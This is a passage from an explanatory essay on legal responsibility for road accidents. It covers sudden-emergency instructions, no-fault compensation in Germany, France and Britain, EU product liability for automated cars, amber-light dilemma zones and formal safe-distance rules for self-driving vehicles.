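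The majority also thought that the instruction misled juries. Jurors might take it as a ruling by the judge that there had been an emergency and that the driver had not caused it. Nobody defined "sudden emergency" for them. Because the instruction was separate, it suggested a lower standard of care, and it drew attention to what the driver did on the ice rather than how fast he was going when he reached it.

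Two judges dissented. Justice Eid agreed that the instruction only repeats the ordinary test, but therefore saw no harm in it. The trial had lasted three days, most of the evidence concerned Johnson's speed and drinking, and the instruction covered only someone in an emergency "through no fault of his or her own". She found it hard to believe that the jury had ignored all this. Justice Boatright added that the court had considered and rejected the same criticisms in 1991.

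The judges mostly agreed about what drivers owe each other but disagreed about how juries think. Other states have split in the same way. The Arkansas Supreme Court abolished the emergency instruction as inherently confusing in *Wiles v. Webb* (1997). A West Virginia opinion (West Virginia Judiciary, 2023) keeps it, provided the judge describes the emergency as one factor in comparing the fault of everyone involved. The majority's concern about timing seems sound whether or not courts keep the instruction, since a jury that starts its inquiry when the driver reaches the ice will miss the speeding that came before.

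### Compensation without fault

The Californian judges left reform to the legislature, and several European legislatures have acted. Under section 7 of Germany's *Road Traffic Act* (2003), the keeper of a vehicle, usually its owner, must compensate anyone injured by its operation. The victim does not have to prove fault. The driver is also liable, but under section 18 he can avoid liability by showing that he was not at fault. If Jenner had crashed his own car in Germany, he could have avoided liability as its driver but would still have had to pay as its keeper.

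A vehicle's keeper escapes liability to an injured bystander only in cases of force majeure. A driving-theory guide, *Force Majeure*, defines this as an event that comes from outside the operation of the vehicle, is too extraordinary to anticipate, and could not have been averted even with the greatest possible care. This excludes a seizure at the wheel, which does not come from outside, and ice in January, which is not extraordinary. In a decision that the University of Texas School of Law has published in translation, a German court held that a technical defect does not free the keeper from liability, even if it has stopped the vehicle on the motorway.

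A more generous exclusion applies between keepers. Under section 17, one keeper owes another nothing if the accident was an "unavoidable event", which requires that the keeper and the driver both took all due care and that the vehicle had no defect or malfunction. Otherwise the court divides the loss according to how far each vehicle caused it. Giving bystanders more protection than other keepers makes sense because a pedestrian, unlike another keeper, has not brought a dangerous machine onto the road.

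Before 2002, the "unavoidable event" test also applied to claims by pedestrians, and it was strict even then. The University of Texas School of Law's *Tort Law* lists a 1956 case in which a motorcycle hit a car that was turning left. Nobody proved that the car's driver was at fault, but the court still held that the accident was not unavoidable. It also took into account the danger of the motorcycle itself.

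France went further with its *Loi n° 85-677 du 5 juillet 1985* (1985). Before then, drivers regularly pleaded force majeure or the victim's own fault, and courts often split the loss, according to a law course by UNJF. Article 2 barred drivers from relying on force majeure or the act of a third party. Victims need only show that a vehicle was "involved". In a case about a petrol fire beside a motorcycle, the Cour de cassation (2025), France's highest civil court, restated that a vehicle is involved if it played any role in the accident.

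A pedestrian's own carelessness counts against their injury claim only if it was inexcusable and the sole cause of the accident. Even then, it does not count against anyone under sixteen or over seventy, or anyone with a severe disability, unless they deliberately sought the harm. The French legislature also dealt with the problem of chaotic settlements, which had worried the Californian court, by requiring the insurer to make the injured person an offer within eight months of the accident. If the offer is late, the compensation earns interest at twice the legal rate.

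The scheme protects drivers much less. A driver's own fault reduces or removes his compensation, and a driver who is hurt when nobody is responsible gets nothing unless he has bought separate cover. According to a text from the Assemblée nationale, French courts and insurers usually treat a crash on ice as bad driving, because ice is normal in winter.

### When the car drives itself

An automated car may have no driver who could be negligent. Under Britain's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must pay the people who suffer damage, including the insured person. The Act covers only vehicles that the government has listed as able to drive themselves safely.

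The Act has no exception for unforeseeable events, and the victim does not have to prove a software fault. But the vehicle must have caused the accident, at least in part. If an automated car is waiting at a red light and a lorry pushes it into a cyclist, a court might well decide that the lorry was the only cause. The Act does not define causation further, so insurers and victims will probably argue about it when the car behaved perfectly.

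Fault can still affect who pays and how much. A victim's own carelessness reduces the payment. A person in charge of the car gets nothing if the accident was wholly due to their negligence in letting it drive itself when it should not have. If an insured person fails to install an update that they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety, and someone outside the policy is hurt as a result, the insurer must pay the victim but can recover money from the insured person as far as the policy allows. After settling a claim, the insurer can also pursue anyone else who was liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer.

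The manufacturer's liability in the European Union will depend on the Product Liability Directive 2024/2853, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, explains that the directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Manufacturers are liable without fault if a defective product causes damage, and a faulty update or a missing security update can make them liable for as long as they control the software. Cars already on the market stay under the old rules.

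National implementation is uneven. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October 2026 and the government published it on 27 October. Januschewsky reports that in Austria the ministry's draft was open for comment until 12 November, but the government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December.

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that, under the directive, a firm selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries to people but not for money the agent loses. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but later withdrew it. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament were divided in October 2026 over bringing such rules back.

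Even under liability without fault, the victim must connect the damage to a defect, meaning that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect. A car without defects can still hit someone, so the manufacturer does not pay for every crash. The directive also gives manufacturers a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may depart from this. Unforeseeability can therefore still defeat a product claim, but the test depends on what science could have revealed, which makes it much harder to satisfy than a test of what one driver could have known.

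### One accident, different payers

Suppose an automated car is taking a bend at a lawful speed when a gust of wind wraps a plastic sheet over its front sensors. The car brakes, slides onto the pavement, hits Anna, who is waiting for a bus, and breaks her hip. Her losses come to €60,000. The owner, who was reading in the back seat, had serviced the car and installed every update.

| Basis of the claim | What Anna must show | Who bears the €60,000 |
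|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Somebody failed to take reasonable care | Anna, unless she can prove carelessness by the maker |
| Keeper liability (Germany) | The car injured her while in operation | The keeper, through the insurer, unless this was force majeure |
| French law of 1985 | The car was involved | The insurer |
| UK Act of 2018 | The car at least partly caused the accident while driving itself | The insurer, which may then claim from others |
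| Product liability (EU) | The car was defective and the defect caused her injury | The manufacturer if there was a defect, otherwise Anna |

The owner did nothing careless, so a negligence claim against him fails, as the claims against Jenner and Tarleton did. In Germany he would probably have to pay as keeper, because rubbish blowing across a road is hardly extraordinary. If a tornado had thrown the car at Anna, the German keeper would have a good case for force majeure, a defence the French insurer would not have.

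The product claim depends on how other cars would have performed. If most of them can slow down safely along the lane they last detected, Anna has good evidence of a defect. If no car on the market could have stayed on the road, the maker has a strong defence, and she would do better to claim against the keeper.

In Britain, on the same facts, the manufacturer might end up paying even if Anna never dealt with it. The insurer would compensate her first and then claim the money back from the manufacturer, provided that the manufacturer was itself liable to her.

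### Does paying without blame make people careless?

The main argument for separating compensation from blame is that victims need money whether or not somebody behaved badly. Lord Wilberforce made this argument in the English case *Snelling v Whitehead*, which the Bermuda judgment quotes. He thought the case ought to attract "automatic compensation regardless of any question of fault", but no such system existed and the courts had no power to create one. A negligence rule makes the victim's income depend on facts about the defendant that have nothing to do with her injury, such as whether his seizure was his first. It also encourages sympathetic courts to find fault where there was little or none.

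Payment without fault is also easier to defend than the strict criminal liability under which Strowger was convicted. A conviction condemns the defendant, and repeated convictions are meant to deter the conduct. Compensation can work more like a price. A legislature can want people to keep driving and still want motorists as a group to pay for the injuries that driving causes.

Strict liability by itself can give people more reason to be careful. Insurance can weaken that effect, and critics make a serious point when they object that people are less careful if they know an insurer will pay. Suppose a heated sensor cover would cut the yearly chance of an accident like Anna's from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 3,000. With losses of €60,000, the expected cost would fall from €60 a year to €20. Someone liable for those losses would save an expected €40 a year, so a cover costing €30 a year would be worth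 having.

Under a negligence rule, an owner who would not be found negligent for going without the cover saves €30 by not buying it. Under keeper liability without insurance, the same owner is €10 better off buying it. With insurance, the result depends on the premium. Owners have the same incentive to buy the cover if the insurer charges €40 less for cars that have it, but none if everyone pays the same premium. The objection is therefore strongest against flat premiums and compensation funds that never seek repayment from anyone.

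As with criminal penalties, the incentive argument is weak for a truly unforeseeable event. But liability can still affect how much people drive and whether manufacturers spend money looking for dangers nobody has noticed yet. The reasoning in *Hammontree* supports strict liability for a company that runs a fleet of automated cars. Unlike Jenner, such a company is in business, can spread the cost over many journeys, and can use what it learns from each crash in the next version of its software.

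Critics have a stronger objection about information. If insurers pay for every accident in the same way, a claims file may not show whether the driver had a first seizure or felt dizzy and carried on. Britain's 2018 Act partly avoids this by letting the insurer look for another liable party after it has paid the victim. But an insurer will investigate only if it expects to recover more than the inquiry costs, so nobody may ever establish the cause of a small accident that requires an expensive technical investigation.

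## The amber light that leaves a driver no lawful option

*The Problem of the Amber Signal Light in Traffic Flow* (Gazis, Herman and Maradudin, 1960) uses simple arithmetic to show how a driver who obeys the speed limit can end up running a red light. When the light turns amber, the car may be too close to the junction to stop safely or comfortably, but too far away to get through before red. The three General Motors researchers called the stretch of road where this happens the dilemma zone. They had heard of a driver in California who got a ticket at a junction where the amber lasted only about a second and a half.

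### Too close to stop, too far to go

Suppose a car is approaching at speed v when the light turns amber. Its driver takes a time t to react and then brakes at a steady rate a. The car covers vt before the braking starts and v²/2a during it, so

stopping distance = vt + v²/2a

If the driver instead continues at speed v, the car travels a distance of vT during an amber of T seconds. A dilemma zone exists whenever the stopping distance is longer than vT.

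Take a car travelling at the speed limit of 20 m/s (72 km/h, or about 45 mph), with a reaction time of 1 s, braking at 3 m/s² and an amber of 3 s:

stopping distance = 20 × 1 + 20²/(2 × 3) = 86.7 m

distance covered during amber = 20 × 3 = 60 m

Drivers within 60 m of the stop line can reach it before the light turns red, and drivers more than 86.7 m away can stop before it. Drivers in the 26.7 m between those distances can do neither. A driver who is 70 m away and keeps going reaches the line half a second after the light turns red.

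The amber closes the gap if it lasts long enough for a car to cover the whole stopping distance. Dividing that distance by v gives

T = t + v/2a = 1 + 20/6 = 4.33 s

Accelerating is a poor solution. A driver already at the speed limit would have to break it, and Gazis and colleagues noted that an ordinary car of the time had little acceleration left at high speed. If the amber is short enough, some drivers cannot beat the red even at full power.

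Braking harder is more promising. The driver at 70 m has 50 m left after reacting and could stop by braking at 4 m/s². At 60 m, stopping would take 5 m/s², which Gazis and colleagues considered very hard but possible. Every driver in this zone could therefore obey the light on a dry road with nobody behind. But on a wet road, or with a lorry close behind, braking that hard could cause a worse accident than the one it avoids. Whether the violation is forced therefore depends on how hard the law requires drivers to brake.

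### Entering and clearing the junction

The calculation so far assumes that a driver only has to cross the stop line before red. Gazis and colleagues required the car to clear the junction completely, which adds the width of the junction, w, and the length of the car, L, to the distance:

T = t + v/2a + (w + L)/v

Clearing a junction 20 m wide in a car 4 m long adds 24 m to the distance, which takes another 1.2 s, so the amber would have to last 5.53 s. With an amber of 3 s, only drivers within 36 m could clear the junction in time, and the dilemma zone would grow from 26.7 m to 50.7 m. To deal with this, many cities now keep the lights red in every direction for a moment after the amber.

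The same drive can be lawful under one rule and a violation under the other:

| Distance when amber begins | Can stop at 3 m/s²? | Enters after | Clears after | Verdict if the driver keeps going |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | No | 1.5 s | 2.7 s | Lawful under both rules |
| 50 m | No | 2.5 s | 3.7 s | Lawful only if entering before red is enough |
| 70 m | No | 3.5 s | 4.7 s | Violation under both rules |
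| 90 m | Yes | 4.5 s | 5.7 s | Violation under both rules, and avoidable |

American states differ on when drivers may enter on amber. According to *The 'twilight zone' of traffic costs lives at stoplight intersections* (2012), some let drivers enter throughout the amber and be in the junction on red if the front axle crossed the line before the light turned red. Traffic engineers call this a permissive rule. Oregon has a restrictive rule, under which drivers must stop on amber if they can do so safely. The restrictive rule excuses the driver at 50 m for passing an amber light. It is less clear that it helps the driver at 70 m, who could not stop comfortably but would reach the line on red.

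The choice of rule also changes how many of the ambers of 1960 count as too short. Gazis and colleagues measured ambers on roads around Detroit and calculated the minimum length for 15 approaches. If drivers had to clear the junction before red, 13 of the 15 ambers were too short even for a driver who reacted in 0.75 s and braked very hard, although one missed by only 0.02 s. If drivers only had to enter before red, all 15 were long enough for that driver, but seven were too short for a driver with the average reaction time of 1.14 s who braked at about 3.3 m/s².

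### Drivers who could obey but cannot decide

Engineers also use "dilemma zone" for the stretch of road where drivers hesitate. Chang, Franz and Lu (2012), in *Design and Evaluation of a Dynamic Dilemma Zone System*, call the zone from the 1960 paper Type I and this one Type II. Drivers in a Type II zone may be able either to stop or to pass, and the usual definition is the range in which 10 to 90 per cent of them stop.

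ZaheriSarabi (2016), in *New Dilemma Zone Mitigation Strategies*, puts the usual boundaries of this zone of indecision at 2.5 and 5.5 seconds from the junction. At 20 m/s that is 50 to 110 m, which includes the whole Type I zone in the example. Drivers' hesitation at 70 m therefore does not by itself show whether they had a lawful option.

Lengthening the amber removes the Type I zone, but drivers can still hesitate. With a 5 s amber, a driver 95 m away could either stop or enter before red. A permissive rule allows either, while a restrictive rule requires the driver to stop. A driver who carries on under the restrictive rule therefore breaks it by choice, though the choice is hurried and may be an honest misjudgement of what was safe.

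ZaheriSarabi found that when signs flashed ahead of the junction to warn of the change, drivers sped up to get through before it, which extended the zone. Maryland tried adapting the signal to drivers instead. At a junction with 89 crashes in about a decade, engineers installed sensors that track approaching cars, so that the signal holds the green, or keeps every direction red, for those caught in the zone.

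### Mats Järlström and the turning driver

The 1960 formula assumes that a driver who doesn't stop continues at the same speed. Drivers who turn have to slow down, so they take longer to cover the same distance.

Mats Järlström, an Oregon resident trained as an electrical engineer, began studying this problem after his wife got a red-light camera ticket in 2013. When he sent his work to the state's engineering board, it investigated him for two years and fined him $500 for publicly criticising traffic-light timing without an engineering licence. He sued, and in December 2018 a federal court ruled almost entirely in his favour, according to the Institute for Justice, which represented him (*Oregon Engineer Makes History With New Traffic Light Timing Formula*, 2020).

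Järlström's formula starts from the same stopping distance, because a driver who is any closer has to go on. Suppose the driver approaches at 20 m/s and makes the turn at 9 m/s. The car travels 20 m during the reaction time and then takes 3.67 s to slow to 9 m/s, which uses another 53.2 m. It covers the last 13.5 m at 9 m/s in 1.5 s. The amber must therefore last 1 + 3.67 + 1.5 = 6.17 s, compared with 4.33 s for a car going straight on. In general, with a turning speed of u,

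T = t + (v − u)/a + u/2a

If u equals v, the middle term disappears and the formula becomes the 1960 one without the distance for clearing the junction. *New ITE guidelines for yellow light timing* (Brenneis, 2020) describes the formula as the basis of the new practice that the Institute of Transportation Engineers (ITE) recommended that year. The ITE also advised a maximum amber of 7 s for left turns. Where nobody has measured traffic speeds, it advised timing the amber for through traffic as if drivers were travelling 7 mph over the limit.

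Many engineers were not convinced. In *How long should a yellow light be?*, the consultancy Kittelson points out that some of the new ambers exceed the 6 s maximum in the national manual on traffic signals. It also questions the assumption that turning drivers hold their speed until the light changes, since they seem to slow down gently well before that. If so, the formula gives them more time than they need. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) is leading a study with more than 20 agencies, and the ITE says in *Traffic Signal Change and Clearance Intervals* that it will review its advice when the study ends.

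### What happens when the amber is longer

If short ambers force violations, lengthening them should reduce violations even if the drivers stay the same. The city of Phoenix commissioned a good test of this. Wu, Karimpour and Jalali Khalilabadi (2023), in *Investigating Road Users' Compliance with Yellow and Clearance Time Intervals*, put sensors at twelve junctions and left the ambers unchanged at three as controls. At the other nine, they lengthened the amber for traffic going straight on by 0.4 to 0.6 s, all at once, in small steps, or on and off in two-week periods.

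The junctions where the city switched the longer amber on and off give the clearest evidence. At one, drivers ran 9.94 red lights per 1,000 vehicles before the change, and 11.09, 10.1 and 9.25 in the later periods when the city restored the old timing. In the three periods with the longer amber, the rates were 5.97, 6.10 and 6.07. A general change in driving habits is unlikely to have followed the signal settings so closely. Among the controls, one rate rose by the end, one fell and one stayed about level, so small differences at single junctions mean little.

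Most reductions for through traffic were between about 30 and 60 per cent. A later article on the study, *Understanding Drivers' Compliance Behavior* (Jalali Khalilabadi, Karimpour and colleagues, 2025), gives average reductions of 83 per cent for through traffic and 72 per cent for left turns. The 83 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with the figures for individual junctions in the city's report, which seem more reliable. Wu and colleagues also found that extending the all-red period did not reduce violations, which is the result one would expect if drivers were having trouble reaching the line in time.

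The usual objection to a longer amber, which the FHWA raises in its leaflet *Yellow Change Intervals*, is that drivers will learn to treat it as extra green. Olson and Rothery (1961), in *Driver Response to the Amber Phase of Traffic Signals*, found no support for this at five junctions, although Chang and colleagues cite their study as supporting it. The best recent evidence also contradicts the objection. Jalali Khalilabadi, Haule and Wu (2026), in *Time series analysis of resampled red-light violations to understand drivers' adaptation*, followed three junctions in the Phoenix area for 496 days after the amber was lengthened. Violations stayed down, with no sign that drivers had adapted.

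Bad signal timing accounts for only some red-light violations. *Reducing red light running through longer yellow signal timing* (Retting, Ferguson and Farmer, 2008) reports that at two junctions in Philadelphia, about one extra second of amber reduced violations by 36 per cent. Red-light cameras then removed 96 per cent of the remainder, or about 61 of every 100 original violations. Since the cameras gave drivers no extra time, most of the drivers behind those 61 violations could presumably have stopped without them.

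### When the city should answer for it

A driver who obeys the speed limit, pays attention and would have to brake dangerously hard to stop has a good claim that whoever timed the signal is responsible for the violation. Although every driver knows a green light may change, a driver could be sure of avoiding the zone in the example only by approaching every green light at no more than 12 m/s on a road with a limit of 20 m/s. Drivers have no way of knowing that this is necessary, because signs do not show how long the amber lasts.

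The engineer does know how long the amber lasts. No one can predict which drivers will be in the wrong place when the light changes, but the city can easily estimate how many will be. If traffic flows freely, with one car every six seconds on average and forty ambers an hour, the 3 s amber will catch about nine cars an hour in the zone where they have no lawful option.

The city's best defence is that longer ambers reduce the number of cars a junction can handle. They do, but adding half a second to two ambers in each of forty cycles an hour takes up only 40 seconds. A city that followed the accepted formula also has a reasonable excuse for what the formula left out, such as turning drivers before Järlström. The excuse gets weaker once the city has complaints or violation counts showing the problem. *Oregon Drivers Could Get Millions in Fines Back if Medford Yellow Light Lawsuit Succeeds*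 (McNamara, October 2026) reports on a class action alleging that the ambers at one junction in Medford are too short for drivers to cross legally. If the claim succeeds, Oregon municipalities may have to repay millions of dollars in fines.

Speeding can return responsibility to the driver. Suppose the city has set the correct amber of 4.33 s, and a driver doing 25 m/s is 120 m away when it begins. The car needs 129 m to stop and can cover only 108 m before red. At the speed limit the driver could have stopped with more than 30 m to spare, so the speeding alone caused the dilemma. Phoenix's allowance of 7 mph over the limit protects some speeding drivers, but in *Following up*, a drivers' advocate told ABC15 that it will not protect someone doing 50 in a 35 mph zone.

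When the amber is also too short, a speeding driver may have been unable to avoid the red-light violation even at the limit. With the 3 s amber, a driver 80 m away can neither stop nor get through in time, whether travelling at 25 m/s or at the 20 m/s limit. It makes sense to punish the speeding driver for speeding and hold the city responsible for the red-light violation. At 70 m, speeding even prevents the violation, because the speeder enters after 2.8 s, while a driver keeping to the limit enters on red.

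Courts rarely know where a car was when the light changed, but a camera can record how long the light had been red when the car crossed the line. In the example, a driver who was too close to stop and drove straight on at or below the speed limit would cross no more than 1.33 seconds into the red, so being too close to stop would not excuse a driver who entered three seconds into the red.

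## Another car cuts in and the safe distance is gone

A driver who keeps to the speed limit may still run a red light, but only at junctions with a short amber. On a motorway, any other driver can put a careful driver in breach of the distance rule at any moment by changing lanes. If a third car moves into the gap between two cars travelling a lawful distance apart, the driver behind is then too close to the new car in front, despite having done nothing.

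The safe distance rule applies to a state, the gap between two cars, so the follower breaks it as soon as the gap is too short, whoever caused the breach. The follower is also usually best placed to restore the distance. Engineers have written unusually exact rules for this case because an automated car must be programmed to brake by the right amount, and its maker wants to know who will be blamed.

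### How much distance is enough

The best-known of these rules come from the driving-technology company Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, set out Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which tries to turn the duty of care from tort law into formulas. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the one behind must keep a distance of at least

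d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

where

- v is the speed of the rear car and u the speed of the front car
- ρ is the rear car's response time
- a is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time
- b is the least it must brake afterwards
- B is the hardest the front car may brake.

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. The first three terms are the distance the rear car covers if it speeds up for the whole response time and then brakes no harder than it has to. The last term is the distance the front car covers in an emergency stop.

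Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, gives example values of 0.3 s for ρ and 2, 4 and 8 m/s² for a, b and B. If both cars are doing 25 m/s (90 km/h), then

d = 7.5 + 0.09 + 81.92 − 39.06 = 50.4 m

A driver who stays 55 m behind therefore complies with the rule. A third car then cuts in 20 m ahead, travelling at 20 m/s. This slower car can stop in a shorter distance, so the safe distance rises to 64.5 m just as the actual distance drops to 20 m.

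### Who must respond

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous only if two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. The sideways distance is safe if the cars could drift towards each other for the response time, then straighten up, and still have a small margin between them. The blame time is the moment the dangerous situation began, which is when the second of the two safe distances was lost. The proper response, which is what each driver must do, depends on which distance was lost second.

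In the example, the third car was already too close lengthwise while it was in the next lane, and only the sideways distance kept the situation safe. Once that distance is gone, both drivers must stop moving sideways towards each other. The follower is driving straight and has nothing to correct, so the third driver breaks the rule by continuing to move over.

If the third car had moved in 70 m ahead of the follower, still at 20 m/s, the follower would have had enough room. If that car then slows to 15 m/s, the safe distance rises to 75.5 m, and this time the lengthwise distance is the last to become unsafe. The follower must start braking at 4 m/s² or more within 0.3 s, while the driver in front only has to avoid braking harder than 8 m/s².

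In a close cut-in, the follower must also take evasive action if the other driver fails to respond properly and a suitable manoeuvre is available. The manoeuvre can be braking or steering, but it must prevent a collision if the other car carries on as it was, bring the two cars out of danger within a set planning time, and not break the follower's duties to anyone else.

Under RSS, anyone who did not make the proper response before a crash is responsible for it. A following driver who could have braked for the car that cut in, but did not, is therefore also responsible, even though the other car took away the safe distance.

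### Cars hidden from view

Drivers often say after a crash that they could not see the other car. RSS requires a car to allow for road users it cannot see, but lets it rule out some possibilities as unreasonable, such as hidden vehicles exceeding certain speeds. For example, a car passing a parked bus need not slow down very much, because it may assume that nothing is about to swing out quickly from in front of the bus. Once a hidden vehicle comes into view, the ordinary duties apply.

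A car may also assume that hidden drivers have been following the rules. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car that is following another at a safe distance when the car in front swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle. The car behind may be unable to stop in time. To guard against this, a driver at 30 m/s who can brake at 10 m/s² would always have to stay about 45 m back, and people on busy motorways don't leave that much room.

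Under RSS, the follower is not responsible for this crash because it was entitled to assume the driver ahead was keeping a safe distance. The driver ahead broke the rules but was not in the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that there may be nobody clearly to blame, a responsibility gap like the one in Shi's case of the prisoner in Montana.

### What the guarantee assumes

RSS includes a theorem that if everyone on the road follows the rules, there will be no collisions. In the single-lane case, the rear car brakes more gently than the front car, so the distance between them is smallest either at the start or when the rear car has stopped. The formula ensures enough distance at both moments. Each time the situation becomes dangerous, the proper response prevents a collision until the situation is safe again or the rear car has stopped. The same argument then applies to the next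 dangerous moment.

Even if both drivers behave well, the theorem holds only if the front car cannot brake harder than B, which the driver behind cannot check. If a car doing 25 m/s brakes at 10 m/s² rather than 8, it stops 7.8 m sooner, and a follower at exactly the safe distance who brakes at the minimum rate will hit it. Raising B makes the rule safer, but with no limit on B the follower would have to treat the car ahead as if it were stationary and stay 89.5 m back. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should choose the values. Hasuo adds that the theorem excludes events such as a comet hitting the car in front.

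The calculated safe distance can also be wrong because the follower's information is out of date. Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, tried to state the rules precisely enough for a computer to check. They noticed that RSS gives a car time to respond to danger but assumes that it learns the other car's position and speed instantly. If the car in front brakes at 8 m/s² from 25 m/s, a reading 0.1 s old makes it look 0.8 m/s faster than it is, and the calculated safe distance is about 2.5 m too short.

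Roohi and colleagues argued informally that cars that follow the rules using delayed readings will crash. One possible repair is to count the delay as part of the response time, but they were unsure how to repair the rules and noted that any repair would need its own proof. Delays also affect blame, because two cars with different readings may calculate different blame times for the same crash. Roohi and colleagues left open whether every crash would still have at least one responsible party.

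RSS comes with a proof that nobody who follows its rules is ever responsible for a crash. This is true by definition, because RSS defines responsibility as failing to follow the rules, and it would be just as true of a much worse set of rules.

None of the automatic checking tools examined could express the problem. In *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021), Elli and Weast call the safe distance "formally verified", but Hasuo wrote a year later that the existing proofs were ordinary mathematics that no machine had checked. He also noted that each type of road situation needs its own rule and proof. The single-lane proof looks sound given its assumptions, so the more serious doubt is how often real traffic satisfies them.

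### Time to restore the gap

Elli and Weast, who worked for Intel when it was Mobileye's parent company, quote a draft EU regulation that requires an automated car to restore the safe distance "at the next available opportunity" after a cut-in. This requirement is sensible but vague, and a computer cannot easily check it.

Temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must be true and when, can express the rule more exactly. The rule can require that at every moment the follower be at a safe distance from the car ahead in its lane, unless that car cut in during the last few seconds. The cut-in is then not a violation, but the follower has a fixed time to restore the safe distance. In Neufeld and colleagues' terms, the rule replaces a maintenance obligation with an achievement obligation until that time runs out.

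The choice of time determines how hard the follower must brake. Suppose the third car stays at 20 m/s after moving in 20 m ahead, and the follower holds 25 m/s for 0.3 s before braking steadily:

| Braking | Time until the distance is safe | Smallest gap on the way | Follower's speed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 2.4 s | 15.4 m | 16.6 m/s |
| 2 m/s² | 4.7 s | 12.3 m | 16.3 m/s |
| 1 m/s² | 9.3 s | 6.0 m | 16.0 m/s |

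If the rule allows three seconds, only the hardest braking in the table is enough, and few people brake that hard for a cut-in. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, used 11,701 recorded cut-ins to work out how hard human drivers brake. Only about one in ten braked harder than 1.96 m/s², and one in a hundred harder than 4.41 m/s². They also cite studies in which drivers took about 8 to 16 s to return to normal following. A short allowance would therefore make automated cars brake much harder than the people behind them expect, but a long one leaves them at risk of a collision if the driver who cut in suddenly brakes.

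A fixed time allowance also has a loophole. In heavy traffic, a new car may cut in every few seconds and restart the allowance, so the follower can comply with the rule without ever having a safe distance. A log of violations alone would not show this problem. It would be better to also record the actual distance and whether the follower was trying to increase it.

### The cut-in test in UN Regulation No. 157

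UN Regulation No. 157 sets the requirements that automated lane-keeping systems must meet before manufacturers can sell them in countries that apply it. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) describes the original version, which covered motorway driving below 60 km/h. A later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h.

The regulation's test for cut-ins uses the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which the follower is closing it. The system must avoid a collision if

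time to collision > w/(2 × 6) + 0.35

where w is the closing speed in metres per second and the result is in seconds. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) models this as a driver who waits 0.35 s and then brakes at 6 m/s². Such a driver closes the gap by 0.35w before braking and by w²/12 during it, and dividing the total by w gives the threshold.

Timing starts when the other car is 30 cm into the lane, and the duty to avoid a collision applies only if the car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 s before that. The test assumes that the other car keeps a steady speed. Below the threshold, the regulation treats the collision as unpreventable and does not require the system to avoid it.

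Suppose a system is driving at 25 m/s when a car doing 15 m/s cuts in. The closing speed is 10 m/s, so the threshold is 1.18 s, or a gap of 11.8 m.

- With a gap of 12.5 m, the time to collision is 1.25 s. The system closes 3.5 m before it brakes and 8.3 m while braking, which leaves 0.7 m. It must avoid the crash.
- With a gap of 11 m, the time to collision is 1.10 s. The system has 7.5 m left when it starts to brake and needs 8.3 m, so it hits the other car at a relative speed of 3.2 m/s, or about 11 km/h. The regulation accepts this.

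The second crash is unpreventable only for a driver who brakes at 6 m/s². A car that reacted just as quickly but braked at 8 m/s² would match the speed of the car ahead with 1.25 m to spare. The threshold is a minimum performance standard, and some cars can exceed it on a dry road.

RSS would require much more room, 75.5 m in both cases, because it allows for an emergency stop by the car in front, whereas the UN test assumes that car will not slow down at all. In the earlier example, where the car doing 20 m/s cut in 20 m ahead, the UN threshold is only 3.8 m. But if that car braked at 8 m/s² as soon as it had moved in, a follower who waited 0.35 s and braked at 6 m/s² would hit it.

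Elli and Weast criticised the 2021 EU draft, which had a cut-in test of the same form. They objected to the 30 cm condition because a car that watches for sideways movement can recognise a cut-in sooner. They also argued that time to collision is a poor way to set distances in general. Two cars travelling at the same speed have no closing speed, so a rule based on time to collision would let them drive almost bumper to bumper. This point about closing speed is correct, though Elli and Weast had an interest in making it because they recommended RSS instead.

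### How the driver models compare

Regulation 157 also describes reference drivers, models of a competent driver that help show whether a collision was avoidable. Researchers often compare two of these models with RSS and the simple driver model implied by the cut-in threshold.

The careful and competent driver lifts off the accelerator and then brakes at up to 7.59 m/s². The fuzzy safety model grades danger from 0 to 1 instead of classing a situation as safe or unsafe, so it can brake early and gently. According to *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the model has a reaction time of 0.75 s, a comfortable braking rate of 4 m/s² and a maximum of 6 m/s². It brakes only if the other car's rear is ahead of its own front and the other car is moving towards its lane.

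The figures for maximum braking can mislead, because in two of the models the braking takes time to build up, at 12.65 m/s³. The last column below gives the distance each model needs to remove a closing speed of 10 m/s, counting from the moment it starts to brake:

| Model | Braking | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| UN cut-in threshold | 6 m/s² at once | 8.3 m |
| Careful and competent driver | Builds up to 7.59 m/s² | 9.5 m |
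| Fuzzy safety model at its limit | Builds up to 6 m/s² | 10.6 m |
| RSS with Hasuo's values | 4 m/s² at once | 12.5 m |

The model that brakes hardest therefore does not need the least room. Including reaction times and the moment each model detects the cut-in could also change the order. A fuzzy model that starts to slow two seconds early may never have to brake at full strength.

*Improvement of Collision Avoidance in Cut-In Maneuvers Using Time-to-Collision Metrics* (2025) compared all four models with a method it proposed. It described the UN threshold as too limited at high speeds, and found that the careful and competent driver model often braked early even when the two cars' speeds were similar. The comparison is mostly descriptive and favours the proposed method, so it is weak evidence about which model is best.

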